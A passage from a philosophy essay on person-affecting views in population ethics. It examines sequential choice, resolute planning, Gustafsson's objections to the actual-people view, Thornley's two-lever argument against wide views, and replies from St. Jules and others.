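EJT finds this hard to believe, because the newcomers would be happy and as well off as everyone else. In the technical sense, giving a stranger £10 instead of £11 also "harms" him. The objection is strong against a view that implies 590 billion units of harm in a world where everybody may be happy. It is weaker against Gloor, since a creator who gives new people the same good life as everyone else has surely met a minimal standard.

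### Options that are gone

Even if Gloor is right that available options matter, options that are no longer available may not. At the last node of the four-outcome tree, nobody can still give the new person 30. If the agent keeps to her plan and chooses A over C, the existing person loses 1 and nobody gains, since C would have given the new person a good life.

Defenders of menu-dependence in these discussions mostly seem to agree. St. Jules told EJT that what is permissible depends on which options are still available, so it can change when one of them goes. Gloor considered someone who has a child at 20 instead of waiting for a technology that would allow a much happier one, and said that when the parent thinks about a second child years later, the earlier choice no longer matters. David Johnston, commenting on Shah's post, offered an explanation that supports the same view. On his account,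 options create obligations, and people deciding whether to create others should consider what they would then owe them. Once B is gone, no one can be obliged to bring it about. These are good reasons to choose by the options still available, but whole-plan evaluation needs an agent who keeps choosing by the original set.

Consulting only the present menu is a problem because agents can change the menu. Gloor's millionaire could burn his fortune and then have a child on the same terms as the poor family, and the child would be no better off for it. Gloor can say that the fault lay in burning the money, but the harm-minimiser in the four-outcome tree does nothing so reckless. She refuses B because she plans to keep A, the right plan by her own ranking, and then finds that C has become the best choice. Each step minimises harm given the menu she faces at the time, but together the steps lead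 to the outcome she ranked last.

Choice theorists have a condition that rules this out, called Path Independence. It requires that dividing a menu into parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu. The harm-minimising view violates this condition. If the agent first compares B with C, she picks B, and then prefers A to B. If she first compares C with A, she picks C, and then prefers B to C. Only the first order leads her to A, the option she chooses when she considers all the options together.

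Simply dropping Path Independence does not solve every problem, however. Cato's *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations* discusses R. T. Stewart's proof that choices satisfying the condition still lead to the Mere Addition Paradox, in which apparently harmless additions of people lead step by step to a huge population with poor lives. Cato shows that weaker conditions are enough to produce the paradox, but also constructs a choice rule that avoids it.

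### With and without resolve

Judging whole plans does give the agent a ranking without cycles. The harm-minimising view also guarantees that the top-ranked plan is never worse for somebody and better for nobody than another plan with the same people, because the worse plan would contain more harm. The rule that ignores absent people does not guarantee this. If Bob is missing from some outcome and Alice gets the same either way, the agent is indifferent between giving Bob 5 and giving him 4.

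A resolute agent gets the outcome she ranks highest. What any other agent gets depends on whether her ranking of the remaining outcomes changes along the way. In the table, the resolute agent ranks the outcomes once, while the others rank them again at each node.

| Rule and tree | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore absent people, two-stage case | Alice 4, Bob 1 | Alice 2, Bob 5 | No Bob; Alice 3 |
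| Minimise harm, two-stage case | No Bob; Alice 3 | No Bob; Alice 3 | No Bob; Alice 3 |
| Total welfare, two-stage case | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 2, Bob 5 |
| Ignore absent people, four outcomes | C | C | C, if A counts as available throughout |
| Minimise harm, four outcomes | A | C | A-minus |
| Total welfare, four outcomes | B | B | B |

The sophisticated harm-minimiser does worst. She foresees that she would choose C at the last node, so at the middle node she would choose B, with a harm total of 10, over C, with 20. At the first node she therefore compares A-minus, with 6, to B, and accepts A-minus. The existing person loses 5 units for nothing, although the agent ranked A first and could have had it by refusing every offer. Ranking all four outcomes together, rather than in pairs, therefore does not protect an agent from the pump if she cannot rely on herself to keep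 to the ranking.

To get A, she has to resolve to refuse both C and A-minus. St. Jules suggested that someone with a person-affecting view might commit only to never completing the last step of a money pump, which in this tree would mean refusing only A-minus. She would then take B, which leaves the existing person with 11 and which she ranks below A-minus.

The naive harm-minimiser ends up with C, which is the best outcome for the existing person and gives the new person a good life. Presentists and total utilitarians both prefer C to A. The case for resolve is therefore weaker here than in the two-stage case, where keeping to the plan at least made Alice better off. Here, the resolute harm-minimiser gives up a unit of the existing person's welfare because of an option that she has already refused and never meant to take.

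All of this assumes that the agent knows every option from the start. St. Jules conceded that commitments for person-affecting views are messy because they depend on which options are likely to turn up later. Suppose the harm-minimiser creates Bob believing that she can only give Alice 4 and Bob 1, then discovers that she could give Alice 2 and Bob 5. Had she known, she would not have created him. Now that he exists, she minimises harm by favouring him, which leaves Alice with 2 instead of the 3 she would have had without Bob.

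## When only actual people count: Gustafsson's three cases

A presentist can tell who counts by seeing who is alive, and a necessitarian or a harm-minimiser can work it out from the available outcomes. Someone who holds the actual-people view also needs to know what she will do. Two agents who face the two-stage case with the same numbers can therefore get opposite verdicts, just because one will create Bob and the other won't.

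### Quine's restriction and its defenders

Quine proposed the view in a few sentences of "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978), which Gustafsson quotes. He wanted a principle that would favour limiting the population and still protect the environment for later generations, so he suggested respecting the interests of only those unborn people who will in fact be born. "We recognize no present unactualized possibilities," he added. Thirty years earlier, he had argued against merely possible things on general philosophical grounds. If there are no merely possible people, we neglect nobody by having fewer children.

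Others have defended much the same restriction, some while writing about abortion. They include Mary Anne Warren (1977), John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1988), Elizabeth Harman (1999), Josh Parsons (2002) and Daniel Cohen (2020). Bax, in *What is Moral Actualism* (2023), gives the example of Kalani, who leaves for New York and so never has a baby she might have had. Since the baby never exists, nothing Kalani does can go against its interests.

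### Verdicts that depend on the choice

Suppose an agent can create Joy, who would be happy, or create nobody. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* (2021), works out what the actual-people view implies, assuming that a happy life is better for a person than never existing. If the agent does not create Joy, no actual person is worse off, so she has done nothing wrong. If she does, Joy is an actual person who is better off for it, so creating her was obligatory. Nobody ever breaks this obligation, because only people who fulfil it have it. Spencer accepts this result and thinks it fits how we look back on such choices, since someone who has created Joy should be glad but someone who hasn't need not feel regret.

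The results are worse when the possible person would be miserable. The view correctly implies that an agent who creates such a person acts wrongly. But if she refrains, the miserable person is not actual and doesn't count, so creating them would have been permissible. Spencer calls such a permission elusive, because the agent would lose it by acting on it. If she has to create one of two equally miserable people, then whichever she creates, she ought to have created the other.

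Philosophers call this dependence of the verdict on the choice normative variance, and some reject any theory that allows it. John Broome thought it quite implausible that what we ought to do could depend on what we do. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden have argued against theories on which what we ought to do sometimes depends on what we believe we will do. Gustafsson mentions variance only as a familiar difficulty that the actual-people view shares with other theories. His earlier paper *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable* (2019) suggests that variance need not be very worrying if an agent can still comply with morality. His new objection is that the view fails to serve the interests of actual people, the only people who are supposed to count.

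### Case One: Alice could have had more

Case One is the two-stage case with the agent's choices filled in. The agent will not create Bob, and she knows in advance that she would favour him if she did. Alice is therefore the only actual person, and only her interests count at the first node. If the agent created Bob, he would be actual too at the second node, and the view would require her to favour him. That would leave Alice with 2, so by backward induction the agent ought not to create Bob, and Alice gets 3. Alice would have had 4 if the agent had created Bob and then favoured Alice.

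A sophisticated presentist ends up in the same place, but she can say that a different set of people counts at each node. The holder of the actual-people view never reaches the second node. Given what she does, Alice is the only person who ever counts, and the view has required choices that are worse for Alice than the opposite choices. Gustafsson says that this cannot be right. It violates a principle he calls Weak Sequential Status-Confined Pareto:

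- Suppose outcome X is better than outcome Y for everyone whose interests matter, and the agent could reach X by some available sequence of choices. Then it is not the case that she ought to make every choice in a sequence that leads to Y.

On the actual-people view, Bob has no interests for the agent to weigh, because she will not create him. He would count if she created him, and he would do badly if she then favoured Alice, but Gustafsson warns against being distracted by this.

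Nor does the argument need utilitarianism, since the comparison with the names swapped already favours Bob at the second node.

The agent would favour Bob at the second node because her own moral view requires it. This counts against a possible defence, that Alice could never really have had 4 because the agent at the first node cannot control what she would do at the second. Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, makes a similar point against anyone who is neutral about creating happy people. One button creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and gives a stranger an extra year of life. A second button cancels the stranger's extra year and lets the new person live to 90. Someone might refuse to press the first button because she knows she would then press the second. Adelstein grants that it can be sensible to avoid a step that would lead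 us to do something we should not, but he finds it irrational to avoid one because it would lead us to do something worthwhile. He adds that such an agent has to hope, at the start, that she will later act wrongly. In Case One, too, creating Bob would be good for Alice only if the agent then did what her view forbids.

### Case Two: the same population, worse off

Case One may not trouble everyone, because the outcome in which Alice has 4 also contains an extra person. In Case Two, Alice is alone both in the outcome that the view prescribes and in a better one.

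| Choices | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first node | 2 | does not exist |
| Go on, then create Bob | 1 | 7 |
| Go on, then leave Bob uncreated | 3 | does not exist |

Alice's mother might face this choice if she could either stay in her home town, where Alice would have a dull childhood, or move to a city. In the city she could raise Alice as an only child, which would be best for Alice, or also have Bob, who would thrive but make Alice's life worse.

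Gustafsson stipulates that the agent will stop at the first node but would create Bob if she went on. Bob would therefore be actual at the second node, and creating him would be right because the total is 8 with him and 3 without him. At the first node, only Alice is actual. Going on would leave Alice with 1, so the agent ought to stop, which gives Alice 2. But the agent could have given Alice 3 by going on and not creating Bob.

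Averaging welfare instead of adding it up makes no difference. The averages at the second node are 4 with Bob and 3 without him, and at the first node the agent again compares 2 with 1.

Gustafsson considers this more worrying than Case One. It violates Weak Sequential Fixed-Population Pareto, which applies only when X and Y contain exactly the same people. If X is better for all of them and the agent could reach it, it is not the case that she ought to make every choice in a sequence that leads to Y. (The published statement swaps X and Y partway through, which must be a slip.)

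Presentists and necessitarians avoid this problem. At the second node Bob does not exist, and his existence still depends on the agent's choice, so neither counts him. Both go on, do not create him, and give Alice 3. The harm-minimiser does the same, because that outcome harms no one. Of the four families, only the actual-people view can require an agent to leave Alice with 2.

### Case Three: the test of naive planning

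Backward induction might seem to be at fault, so Gustafsson also tests the actual-people view with possibilism, in the form that amounts to naive choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates possibilism with an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing you can do is to accept and be pleasant, but if you accept you will get drunk and ruin the day. A possibilist thinks you should accept anyway, because you could behave well. Gustafsson runs this test even though he thinks the actual-people view fits better with planning by prediction, which ignores merely possible acts just as the view ignores merely possible people.

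Case One is still a problem for this view. The agent will not create Bob, so only Alice counts at the first node, and the view prescribes creating Bob and then favouring him, as the naive presentist did. Following both prescriptions leaves Alice with 2, whereas she would have 3 if the agent did nothing.

In Case Two, the best plan for Alice is to go on and leave Bob uncreated, so the agent ought to go on. If she did, she would create Bob, so he would be actual and she ought to create him. The prescribed choices lead to 1 for Alice and 7 for Bob. No other outcome contains both of them, so the fixed-population principle has nothing to object to. (The status-confined principle still does, since Alice could have had 2.)

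Gustafsson therefore builds a third case, with three nodes and some lives that are not worth living. The agent can stop at the first node or go on. At the second node, she can create Bob at −8 or wait. If she waits, she can create him at −2 or not create him.

| Choices | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | does not exist | 1 |
| Go on, create Bob at the second node | 2 | −8 | −6 |
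| Go on, wait, create Bob at the third node | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Go on, wait, leave Bob uncreated | −1 | does not exist | −1 |

She will in fact stop. If she reached the second node she would wait, and if she reached the third she would create Bob. Naive planning then works out as follows:

- At the first node only Alice is actual. The best she could have is 2, so the agent ought to go on.
- At the second node Bob would be actual as well, because the agent would go on to create him. The best remaining total is −1, so she ought to wait.
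- At the third node Bob would again be actual. The agent ought to leave him uncreated, because −1 is better than −4.

An agent who made each of these choices would end up with Alice as the only person, at −1. If the agent had stopped, Alice would still have been the only person, but at 1. The same person exists in both outcomes, so the naive version violates the fixed-population principle after all. The average version also violates it.

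One could object that the agent in this story breaks the rule at the very first step, since she ought to go on and instead stops. Gustafsson replies that every available sequence of choices breaks it somewhere:

| What the agent does | Who is actual | Where she goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Alice | first node: for Alice, the plan that gives her 2 is best |
| Goes on, creates Bob at −8 | Alice and Bob | second node: waiting and leaving him uncreated is better |
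| Goes on, waits, creates Bob at −2 | Alice and Bob | third node: leaving him uncreated is better |
| Goes on, waits, leaves Bob uncreated | Alice | second node: for Alice, creating Bob at −8 was best |

If she creates Bob at either node, her choice at the first node is also wrong, because stopping gives the two of them the best total. Every complete sequence of choices includes at least one wrong choice, even though an agent can choose rightly at any single node. Gustafsson's earlier paper treated this failure as more serious than normative variance.

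His reply does not help with Case One. There, an agent who creates Bob and then favours him does everything naive planning requires. Bob is actual, so he counts from the first node, and the plan is the best one at 7. Neither of the other outcomes is better for both people. Case Three is the stronger objection, because the naive version goes wrong in Case One only in what it prescribes to an agent who won't follow it, and a defender could reasonably think that less serious.

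### How much depends on the stipulated choices

With backward induction, the agent in Case One complies with her view, and she would also comply if she acted differently. An agent who is going to create Bob and favour him has to count him from the start. For her, creating Bob is worth 7 and not creating him is worth 3, so she ought to create him. Gustafsson's objection applies only to an agent who declines to create Bob, but that is enough, because she has followed the view correctly and Alice is still worse off than she could have been.

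In Case Two, an agent can comply with the view whether she leaves Alice with 1, 2 or 3. If she will go on and create Bob, he counts, and the total of 8 justifies creating him. If she will go on but not create him, he doesn't count, and Alice's 3 justifies that. If she will stop because she would otherwise create him, stopping is justified too. Someone who wanted advice about the move to the city would learn only that her decision will be right, provided she has predicted it correctly. Spencer reports that the philosopher Krister Bykvist has raised a general worry of this sort, that an agent has to know what she will do before she can apply the theory, and by then there is no point in deliberating.

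Cohen has tried to make the view usable by someone who does not know what she will do. According to *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025), he treats wrongness as a matter of degree and tells the agent to minimise expected wrongness. If she has to create one of two miserable people, she should create the less miserable one. The advice is sensible, but it does not seem to help in Case One, where an agent who will favour Bob if she creates him does no wrong whichever first step she takes.

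### Other ways of deciding who is actual

Gustafsson targets what Hare called Strong Actualism, under which the agent at each node judges all her options by the interests of the people who would exist given what she would actually do there. Under Weak Actualism, she judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if she chose it. Weak Actualism avoids the requirement to leave Alice with 3. Not creating Bob is permissible because 3 is better for Alice than 2, and creating him is permissible because 7 is better than 3. Gustafsson's principles don't cover this choice, since they concern only what the agent ought to do and she may either create Bob or not.

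Gustafsson sets Weak Actualism aside because it conflicts with compelling principles about how obligations and permissions fit together. Campbell and Kaczmarek illustrate this kind of problem with an agent who must create either a person with an awful life or one with an even worse life. Each choice is bad for the person she creates, so Weak Actualism forbids both.

Another option is to fix the list of actual people and use it even at nodes that the agent will never reach. Gustafsson calls this Super-Strong Actualism. In Case One it would exclude Bob at the second node as well, so favouring Alice would be right at that node. Gustafsson doubts that anyone could apply the theory. If an agent had reached the second node, Bob would exist, and she could not know that hers was not the actual world. Backward induction depends on how she would apply the theory in that position. Gustafsson also changes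 the numbers so that favouring Alice gives her 2 instead of 4, while Bob still gets 1. The two divisions are then equally good for Alice, and Super-Strong Actualism is indifferent between giving Bob 5 and giving him 1.

### Whether resolve would help

A resolute presentist got 4 for Alice by creating Bob and keeping to her plan. Gustafsson does not discuss resolute agents in this paper, but a footnote about choosing among Case One's three outcomes in a single act suggests how they would fare. The only permissible outcome would be the one that favours Alice if the agent left Bob uncreated, and the one that favours Bob if the agent created him, however she divided the welfare.

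So the presentist's plan, to create Bob and favour Alice, is best only for an agent who will not carry it out. If she is going to carry it out, Bob is actual, and the plan to favour him beats it by 7 to 5. A resolute agent who holds the actual-people view therefore cannot adopt the presentist's plan as the best one. The only plan that is still best when she adopts it is to create Bob and favour him. That plan leaves Alice with 2 and takes no resolve, since the agent would favour Bob at the second node anyway.

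Spencer proposes a similar condition for single choices, and one can extend it to whole plans. An option stably maximises value if it is best for actual people and would also be best for the people who would exist if the agent chose it. If any option meets this condition, only options that meet it are permissible. In Case Two, the condition allows the agent to leave Alice alone with 3, or to create Bob at 7 if that is what the agent is going to do. It never allows the agent to leave Alice alone with 2, so it avoids the violation of the fixed-population principle.

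In Case Three, no plan passes. If the agent stops, Alice is the only actual person and would have been better off if the agent had created Bob at −8. If the agent creates him, he counts, and stopping would have been better. For such cases, Spencer considers a rule of least regret, where the regret of an option is how much better the agent could have done for the people who would exist if she chose it. Stopping has a regret of 1, because Alice could have had 2. The other three plans have regrets of 7, 5 and 3, in the order of the table, so the agent stops and Alice has 1.

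This breaks the status-confined principle, since Alice is the only actual person and could have had 2. But few people would want the agent to create Bob at −8 to give Alice one extra unit. The principle is a fair test of a view on which only the interests of actual people matter, but it is less convincing as a requirement on every moral view.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published reply to Gustafsson's paper. Campbell and Kaczmarek do not discuss it, but their objection to actualist views applies to the resolute agent's plan in Case One. Their character Wilma has 10 if she remains childless. If she has a miserable child, Pebbles, she has 12 and Pebbles has −1. If she first pays for an expensive cure, she has 2 and Pebbles has 10. On the actualist views they examine, including Spencer's, Wilma can avoid wrongdoing only by paying for the cure and having Pebbles. Remaining childless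 is wrong on these views because she would then be the only actual person, and she would have been better off with a miserable child. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap, and think it defeats the purpose of a view meant to leave people free not to have children.

The trap works whenever the child gains more from the generous option than the other person loses. In Case One, Bob gains 4 and Alice loses 2. An actualist who chooses among whole plans by Spencer's condition and the rule of least regret must therefore create Bob and leave Alice with 2, although she would have had 3 if Bob had not been created.

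Campbell and Kaczmarek consider two repairs for cases where no option stably maximises value. One permits every option, and the other permits an option if whatever beats it is itself beaten. The idea behind the second is that Wilma need not set out towards an outcome she would not be permitted to reach. Either repair would let the agent leave Bob uncreated. But Campbell and Kaczmarek reject both repairs because either would also let Wilma create a child with a hellish life for a slight benefit to herself. In Case Three, both would allow an agent to create Bob at −8 so that Alice could have 2 instead of 1.

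## Can an earlier choice change what is permitted now?

A resolute agent lets an earlier plan determine what she does now, and her critics object that only the future should count. Thornley raises a similar objection to a large group of person-affecting views, whether or not their holders accept resolute choice. He argues that, on these views, what an agent may do now depends either on whom she created or declined to create years ago, or on whether she carries out her choices in one movement or two, and neither seems to matter.

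### Narrow and wide views

The argument begins with a single choice in which an agent must create either Amy, at welfare level 1, or Bobby, at level 100. Nobody else is affected. Derek Parfit called this kind of choice the non-identity problem. Amy's life would be barely good, but creating her does not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and Bobby cannot complain if he never exists.

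In Parfit's terminology, which Thornley follows, a narrow person-affecting view permits the agent to create Amy, while a wide one requires the agent to create Bobby. Presentism and necessitarianism are narrow, because on these views neither Amy nor Bobby counts at the time of the choice. The harm-minimising view can be either. It is narrow if a person can fall short only of what that same person could have had, because then neither choice harms anyone. Meacham's version is wide, because it matches up different people across outcomes and so gives Amy a shortfall of 99.

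Thornley argues against narrow views by adding a third option, in which both Amy and Bobby are created at level 10. A narrow view must then do one of three things. It could permit creating Amy alone, although she would be better off in the third option and everyone in that option has an equally good life. It could permit creating both, although Bobby loses 90 units so that a mediocre life can be added. Or it could permit only creating Bobby alone, a pattern Thornley calls "Losers Can Dislodge Winners".

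### Two choices instead of one

Wide views avoid that trilemma, because they can require the agent to create Bobby whether or not the third option is available. They have difficulty when the agent can decide about Amy and Bobby separately. In the case Thornley calls Two-Shot Non-Identity, the agent first makes a final choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating nobody. Later the agent chooses between creating Bobby at 100 and creating nobody.

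On any person-affecting view, she may choose either option in each choice taken alone. But suppose she creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby. Amy then exists at level 1 and Bobby doesn't exist, which is the outcome that a wide view forbids in the single choice.

A *permissive* wide view always allows this pair of choices. But wide views were meant to explain why a prospective parent should not have a child with poor prospects now if she could wait and have a different child with much better prospects. Having a child now rarely prevents anyone from having another later, so most such parents are in the two-choice case. A permissive view lets them have the first child and stop there, and Thornley expects many people to object to this.

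On a *restrictive* wide view, earlier choices can limit what is permitted now. A woman who had a child with a barely good life must then have a second child if the second would be happier, even decades later. People are often drawn to person-affecting views because they don't want morality to demand this. The view also implies that if she once declined to have a child whose welfare would have been 101, she may not now have a child whose welfare would be 100. Thornley imagines a friend who asks for advice about having a baby. Before answering, we would have to ask about all the children she has had or turned down, and we might have to tell her not to have a child whose life would be wonderful.

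An *intermediate* view is permissive in some cases and restrictive in others. On such a view, the pair of choices might be wrong only if the agent foresaw, when she created Amy, that she would be able to create Bobby. Someone defended a version of this view in an online discussion of the paper, with the example of a man who has two batches of sperm left, each enough for one child. A child from the first batch would be blind in one eye. If the man knows about both batches and wants one child, he should use the second. If he thinks the second is lost, has a child from the first, and then hears that the laboratory has found the missing batch, he can reasonably say that one child is enough.

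This seems right about the man, but even if the friend had known all along which choices she would face, it would still be strange to forbid her a wonderful child because she had declined a slightly happier one. On another intermediate view, the pair of choices is wrong only if the agent intended from the start not to create Bobby. Thornley doubts that intentions ever affect what is permissible, as opposed to what is blameworthy. He adds that those who disagree are thinking of good and bad intentions, and an intention about whether to have a second child is neither.

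### The proof with two levers

These objections apply to particular wide views, and a better one might avoid them. Thornley therefore offers a proof that covers all wide views. In the proof, two levers, both up at the start, control who will exist. The agent first decides whether to create Amy by pulling the left lever, then whether to prevent Bobby's creation by pulling the right lever.

| Left lever | Right lever | Result | Possible if the levers are lashed together? |
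|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | Bobby at 100 | yes |
| up | down | nobody | no |
| down | up | Amy at 1, Bobby at 100 | no |
| down | down | Amy at 1 | yes |

If someone lashes the levers together, the agent can only pull both or neither. The proof then runs as follows:

1. With the levers lashed, the agent faces the single choice between Amy and Bobby. On a wide view, it is wrong to pull both.
2. Suppose that lashing makes no moral difference. Then it is also wrong to pull both levers when they move separately. So if the agent has already pulled the left lever, it is wrong for her to pull the right one.
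3. Suppose that past choices make no moral difference either. Then it is wrong to pull the right lever even if she left the other one up.
4. Pulling the right lever means declining to create Bobby. The agent is therefore required to create him, whatever she did about Amy.
5. But every person-affecting view permits her to decline, so the assumptions contradict one another.

Anyone who holds a wide view must reject one of the two suppositions. A permissive view conflicts with the first, because it forbids pulling both levers when they are lashed together and allows it when they are not. A restrictive view conflicts with the second. Intermediate views conflict with one or the other, depending on the case.

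The second step needs more argument, however, because even if it is wrong to pull both levers, it does not follow that the second pull is wrong. The wrong act may have been the first pull, or the pair may be wrong although neither pull is, a possibility that Thornley mentions when he describes restrictive views.

He has since revised the paper. An earlier abstract described a trilemma for narrow views and a problem with sequential choice for wide ones. In the Global Priorities Institute's current abstract for the 2024 working paper, Thornley calls the argument "a dilemma over trilemmas" and says that wide views face a trilemma in the two-choice case as well. The lever proof's conclusion can already be avoided in three ways, by letting lashing matter, letting past choices matter, or requiring the agent to create Bobby, so the revision may mostly change the presentation. As of October 2026,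 the paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

### Amy's fate is sealed

Thornley expects most defenders of wide views to appeal to past choices, since few people will want to say that a piece of rope affects what is permissible. These defenders can point to resolute choice. If nothing in the past could affect what an agent may do now, McClennen's resolute agent would be wrong to treat her plan as binding. Thornley cites the usual objections to resolute choice but does not rely on them. He allows that past choices may matter in some cases, such as money pumps, and denies only that they matter in this one.

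To show this, he asks for whose sake the agent would have to create Bobby once she has created Amy. It cannot be for Amy's sake, because Amy already exists and creating Bobby will not affect her. It might be for Bobby's sake, but people with person-affecting views commonly deny that existing can be better for someone than not existing. Or it might be for nobody's sake, but that would be an odd claim for someone with a person-affecting view to make. Besides, either of the last two reasons would apply equally if the agent had never created Amy, so it would support a requirement to create Bobby in every case.

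Many existing defences of the wide verdict also fail to explain the second choice. James Woodward argued that creating Amy instead of Bobby would violate her rights, and Seana Shiffrin argued that it would wrongly impose harm on her to benefit her. Caspar Hare argued that it would be worse for "the agent's child", meaning whichever child she has. Johann Frick argued that an agent choosing between two possible people has a reason to create the one for whom she can better meet the moral standard that will apply once that person exists. These arguments could explain why the agent should choose Bobby over Amy in the single choice, but not why she must add Bobby after Amy, when she is no longer choosing between them.

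Counterexamples to what Thornley says here are hard to find. Past choices often affect what we may do, but usually because someone has a stake in them, as Alice would if the agent had made her a promise. A donor who has already given away half her income is permitted to turn down the next appeal, even though the need is as great as before, because she has borne the cost of her earlier gifts. In the two-choice case, by stipulation, Bobby's life would be the same whatever the agent did about Amy, and the agent's choice now affects nobody but Bobby. If Amy wanted a brother, as she might in a real family, her parents should consider that, whether or not he would be happier than she is.

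Resolve also achieves less here than in the two-stage case, where it at least benefited Alice. Suppose a resolute holder of a wide view plans to create both Amy and Bobby, creates Amy, and then creates Bobby because that was the plan. She has avoided creating Amy alone, which her view ruled out at the start. But on her view, adding a happy person is neutral, so the outcome with both is no better than the outcome with Amy alone.

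So a defender of wide views should grant that the agent, having created Amy, is free to decline to create Bobby. The argument about Amy's fate supports only that conclusion. It does not show that the agent was right to create Amy, or that lashing the levers makes no difference.

### What lashing takes away

Lashing the levers together removes two of the four outcomes, the one with both people and the one with nobody. The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that this could explain why the verdict changes. The agent may create Amy alone when she could also create both people or neither, but not when she must create exactly one of them.

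Thornley replies with a case in which an agent has four buttons. The first creates Amy alone, the second Bobby alone, the third both and the fourth neither. If Risberg's explanation is right, the agent may press the first button. This is consistent with the definition of a wide view, which covers only cases where the agent must create one person or the other, but it goes against the spirit of such views. Someone who thinks it wrong to create Amy when she could have created Bobby will hardly change her mind on learning that she could also create both. It is also unclear why the option of creating both should count in favour of creating Amy alone.

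Spencer had considered a similar pair of choices in 2021 and concluded that we should give up wide views and accept a narrow one. According to Thornley, the argument has three premises. The first is that we may decline to create happy people but must not create miserable ones. The second is an agglomeration principle, which allows us to combine permissible choices. The third is a variant of the economist Amartya Sen's condition Alpha, on which an option that is permissible on a large menu remains permissible when other options are removed. Roughly, the agent may create Amy and may decline to create Bobby, so she may do both. Creating only Amy is therefore permissible when all four outcomes are available. By Alpha, it is still permissible when the only alternative is creating only Bobby, which is the narrow verdict.

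On this reading, Risberg's reply gives up Alpha to keep agglomeration, the principle that permissible choices always combine into a permissible pair. The four-button case shows how serious a drawback giving up Alpha is. One can instead keep Alpha and reject agglomeration.

### Judging foreseen choices together

Michael St. Jules took this second course in the comments on Thornley's forum post, which appears under the name EJT. He at first called the four-button answer to Risberg uncharitable, but agreed with it after rereading it. On the view he proposed instead, an agent considers in advance all the choices she knows she will face. Any option or series of choices that would result in Amy alone is impermissible as long as the agent can still bring about Bobby alone. Everything else is permissible by default.

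| Situation | May the agent bring about Amy alone? |
|---|---|
| Four buttons | No, because another button creates Bobby alone |
| Levers lashed together | No, because leaving both up creates Bobby alone |
| Levers separate, neither pulled yet | No, though she may pull either one by itself |
| Levers separate, left one already pulled | Yes, because Bobby alone is out of reach |

On this view, the lever proof fails at its second step. A plan to pull both levers is wrong whether or not they are lashed, but once the agent has pulled the left one, it isn't wrong to pull the right. St. Jules argued that by then she can no longer "pull both". She can only pull the remaining lever, which prevents Bobby's creation but does not create Amy, so a different verdict is not surprising. The view also has better implications for the friend who wants a baby. If she once turned down a child who would have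 been at 101, that child is no longer possible, and she may have the one at 100.

It does leave the agent a way to reach Amy alone by permissible steps. A naive agent might create Amy while planning to create Bobby too, then lose interest, and she is then permitted to stop at one child. A sophisticated agent who expects to lose interest would not create Amy unless she can bind herself to create Bobby. St. Jules thought that an agent who creates Amy without binding herself has already made her mistake, and is free to decide about Bobby as she likes. He compared her to Parfit's hitchhiker, who should have bound himself in advance but has no reason to pay if he reaches town anyway.

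St. Jules originally called this resolute choice but changed the term to "precommitment", which he found clearer. The difference matters because an agent who is merely resolute still has a second choice to make, and on St. Jules's view she may then decline to create Bobby. His view therefore gives her a reason to bind herself in advance but no reason to be resolute later.

In reply, EJT pointed out that the hitchhiker should bind himself because it is best for him, and asked what the corresponding reason could be here. The agent doesn't benefit Amy by binding herself to create Bobby. If binding herself is better for Bobby, then existing must be better for him than not existing, and it seems the agent would have to create him even if Amy had never been in question. If the agent cannot bind herself, she faces the original dilemma again. Either she must create Bobby, in which case the past affects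 what she may do now, or she may decline, in which case she may pull the levers in two movements but not in one.

St. Jules answered that the hitchhiker's reason comes from his values, which need not be selfish. A total utilitarian who thought he could do more good with the fare than the driver would, and who did not much mind breaking promises, would be left in the desert too. Someone with a wide view has reason to bind herself because doing so leads to a better outcome by the standards of that view. St. Jules explained those standards with an idea from Frick. It is better to make a promise we will keep than one we will break, but it is not better to make a promise than to make none. Similarly, creating someone whose life goes very well is better than creating someone else whose life barely goes well, but it is not better than creating nobody.

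The comparison with promises makes the wide view easier to understand. It also confirms part of what Thornley suspected, because it implies that the outcome with Bobby alone is better than the outcome with Amy alone, though it is better for neither of them. But this is already true in the single choice, so anyone who objects to it should object to wide views even before a second lever is added.

When pressed, St. Jules guessed that his view makes permissibility depend on lashing, and said he did not find this very objectionable. He may have conceded more than he needed to, because the only plan available in both versions of the case is to pull both levers, and he judges that plan wrong in both.

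A more serious difficulty is that what the agent "can still bring about" has two readings. Suppose she knows that she will never create Bobby, whatever she does about Amy. If Bobby alone counts as available because she could create him, then she may not create Amy, even though nobody will exist if she doesn't. A person-affecting view is supposed to leave her free in such a choice. If Bobby alone does not count as available, because she will not create him, then she may create Amy and later decline to create Bobby, as permissive views allow. St. Jules recommends backward induction, which relies on predictions and so fits the second reading better.

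The view does better when the agent wants exactly one child and will create Bobby only if she does not create Amy now. Her first choice is then in effect a choice between the two of them, as it is for Parfit's prospective parent. Whether Amy will exist is still undecided, so the explanations that Hare and Frick gave for the single choice apply, and the parent should wait. The view therefore covers the example that first made wide views attractive, without requiring her to have a child she does not want.

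### The same puzzle without new people

The conflict behind the lever proof also arises outside the ethics of creating people. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* examines similar arguments that Joe Horton made against partial aggregation, the view that enough people facing paralysis can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Wu separates judgments of each choice, of the sequence of choices, and of the final outcome compared with another in a single choice. Wu shows that several common beliefs conflict with principles that seem obvious, such as that a sequence is permissible if each choice in it is, and that an outcome is permissible if the sequence leading to it is.

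In one example, you don't prefer coffee to tea or tea to coffee, and adding a dollar to just one of them would not give you a preference. On Monday you can have coffee and a dollar, or tea. On Tuesday you can have tea and a dollar, or coffee. It seems permissible to choose plain tea on Monday and plain coffee on Tuesday. You would then have had one cup of each and no money, when you could have had one cup of each and two dollars, and nobody who likes money would choose the first outcome over the second in a single choice.

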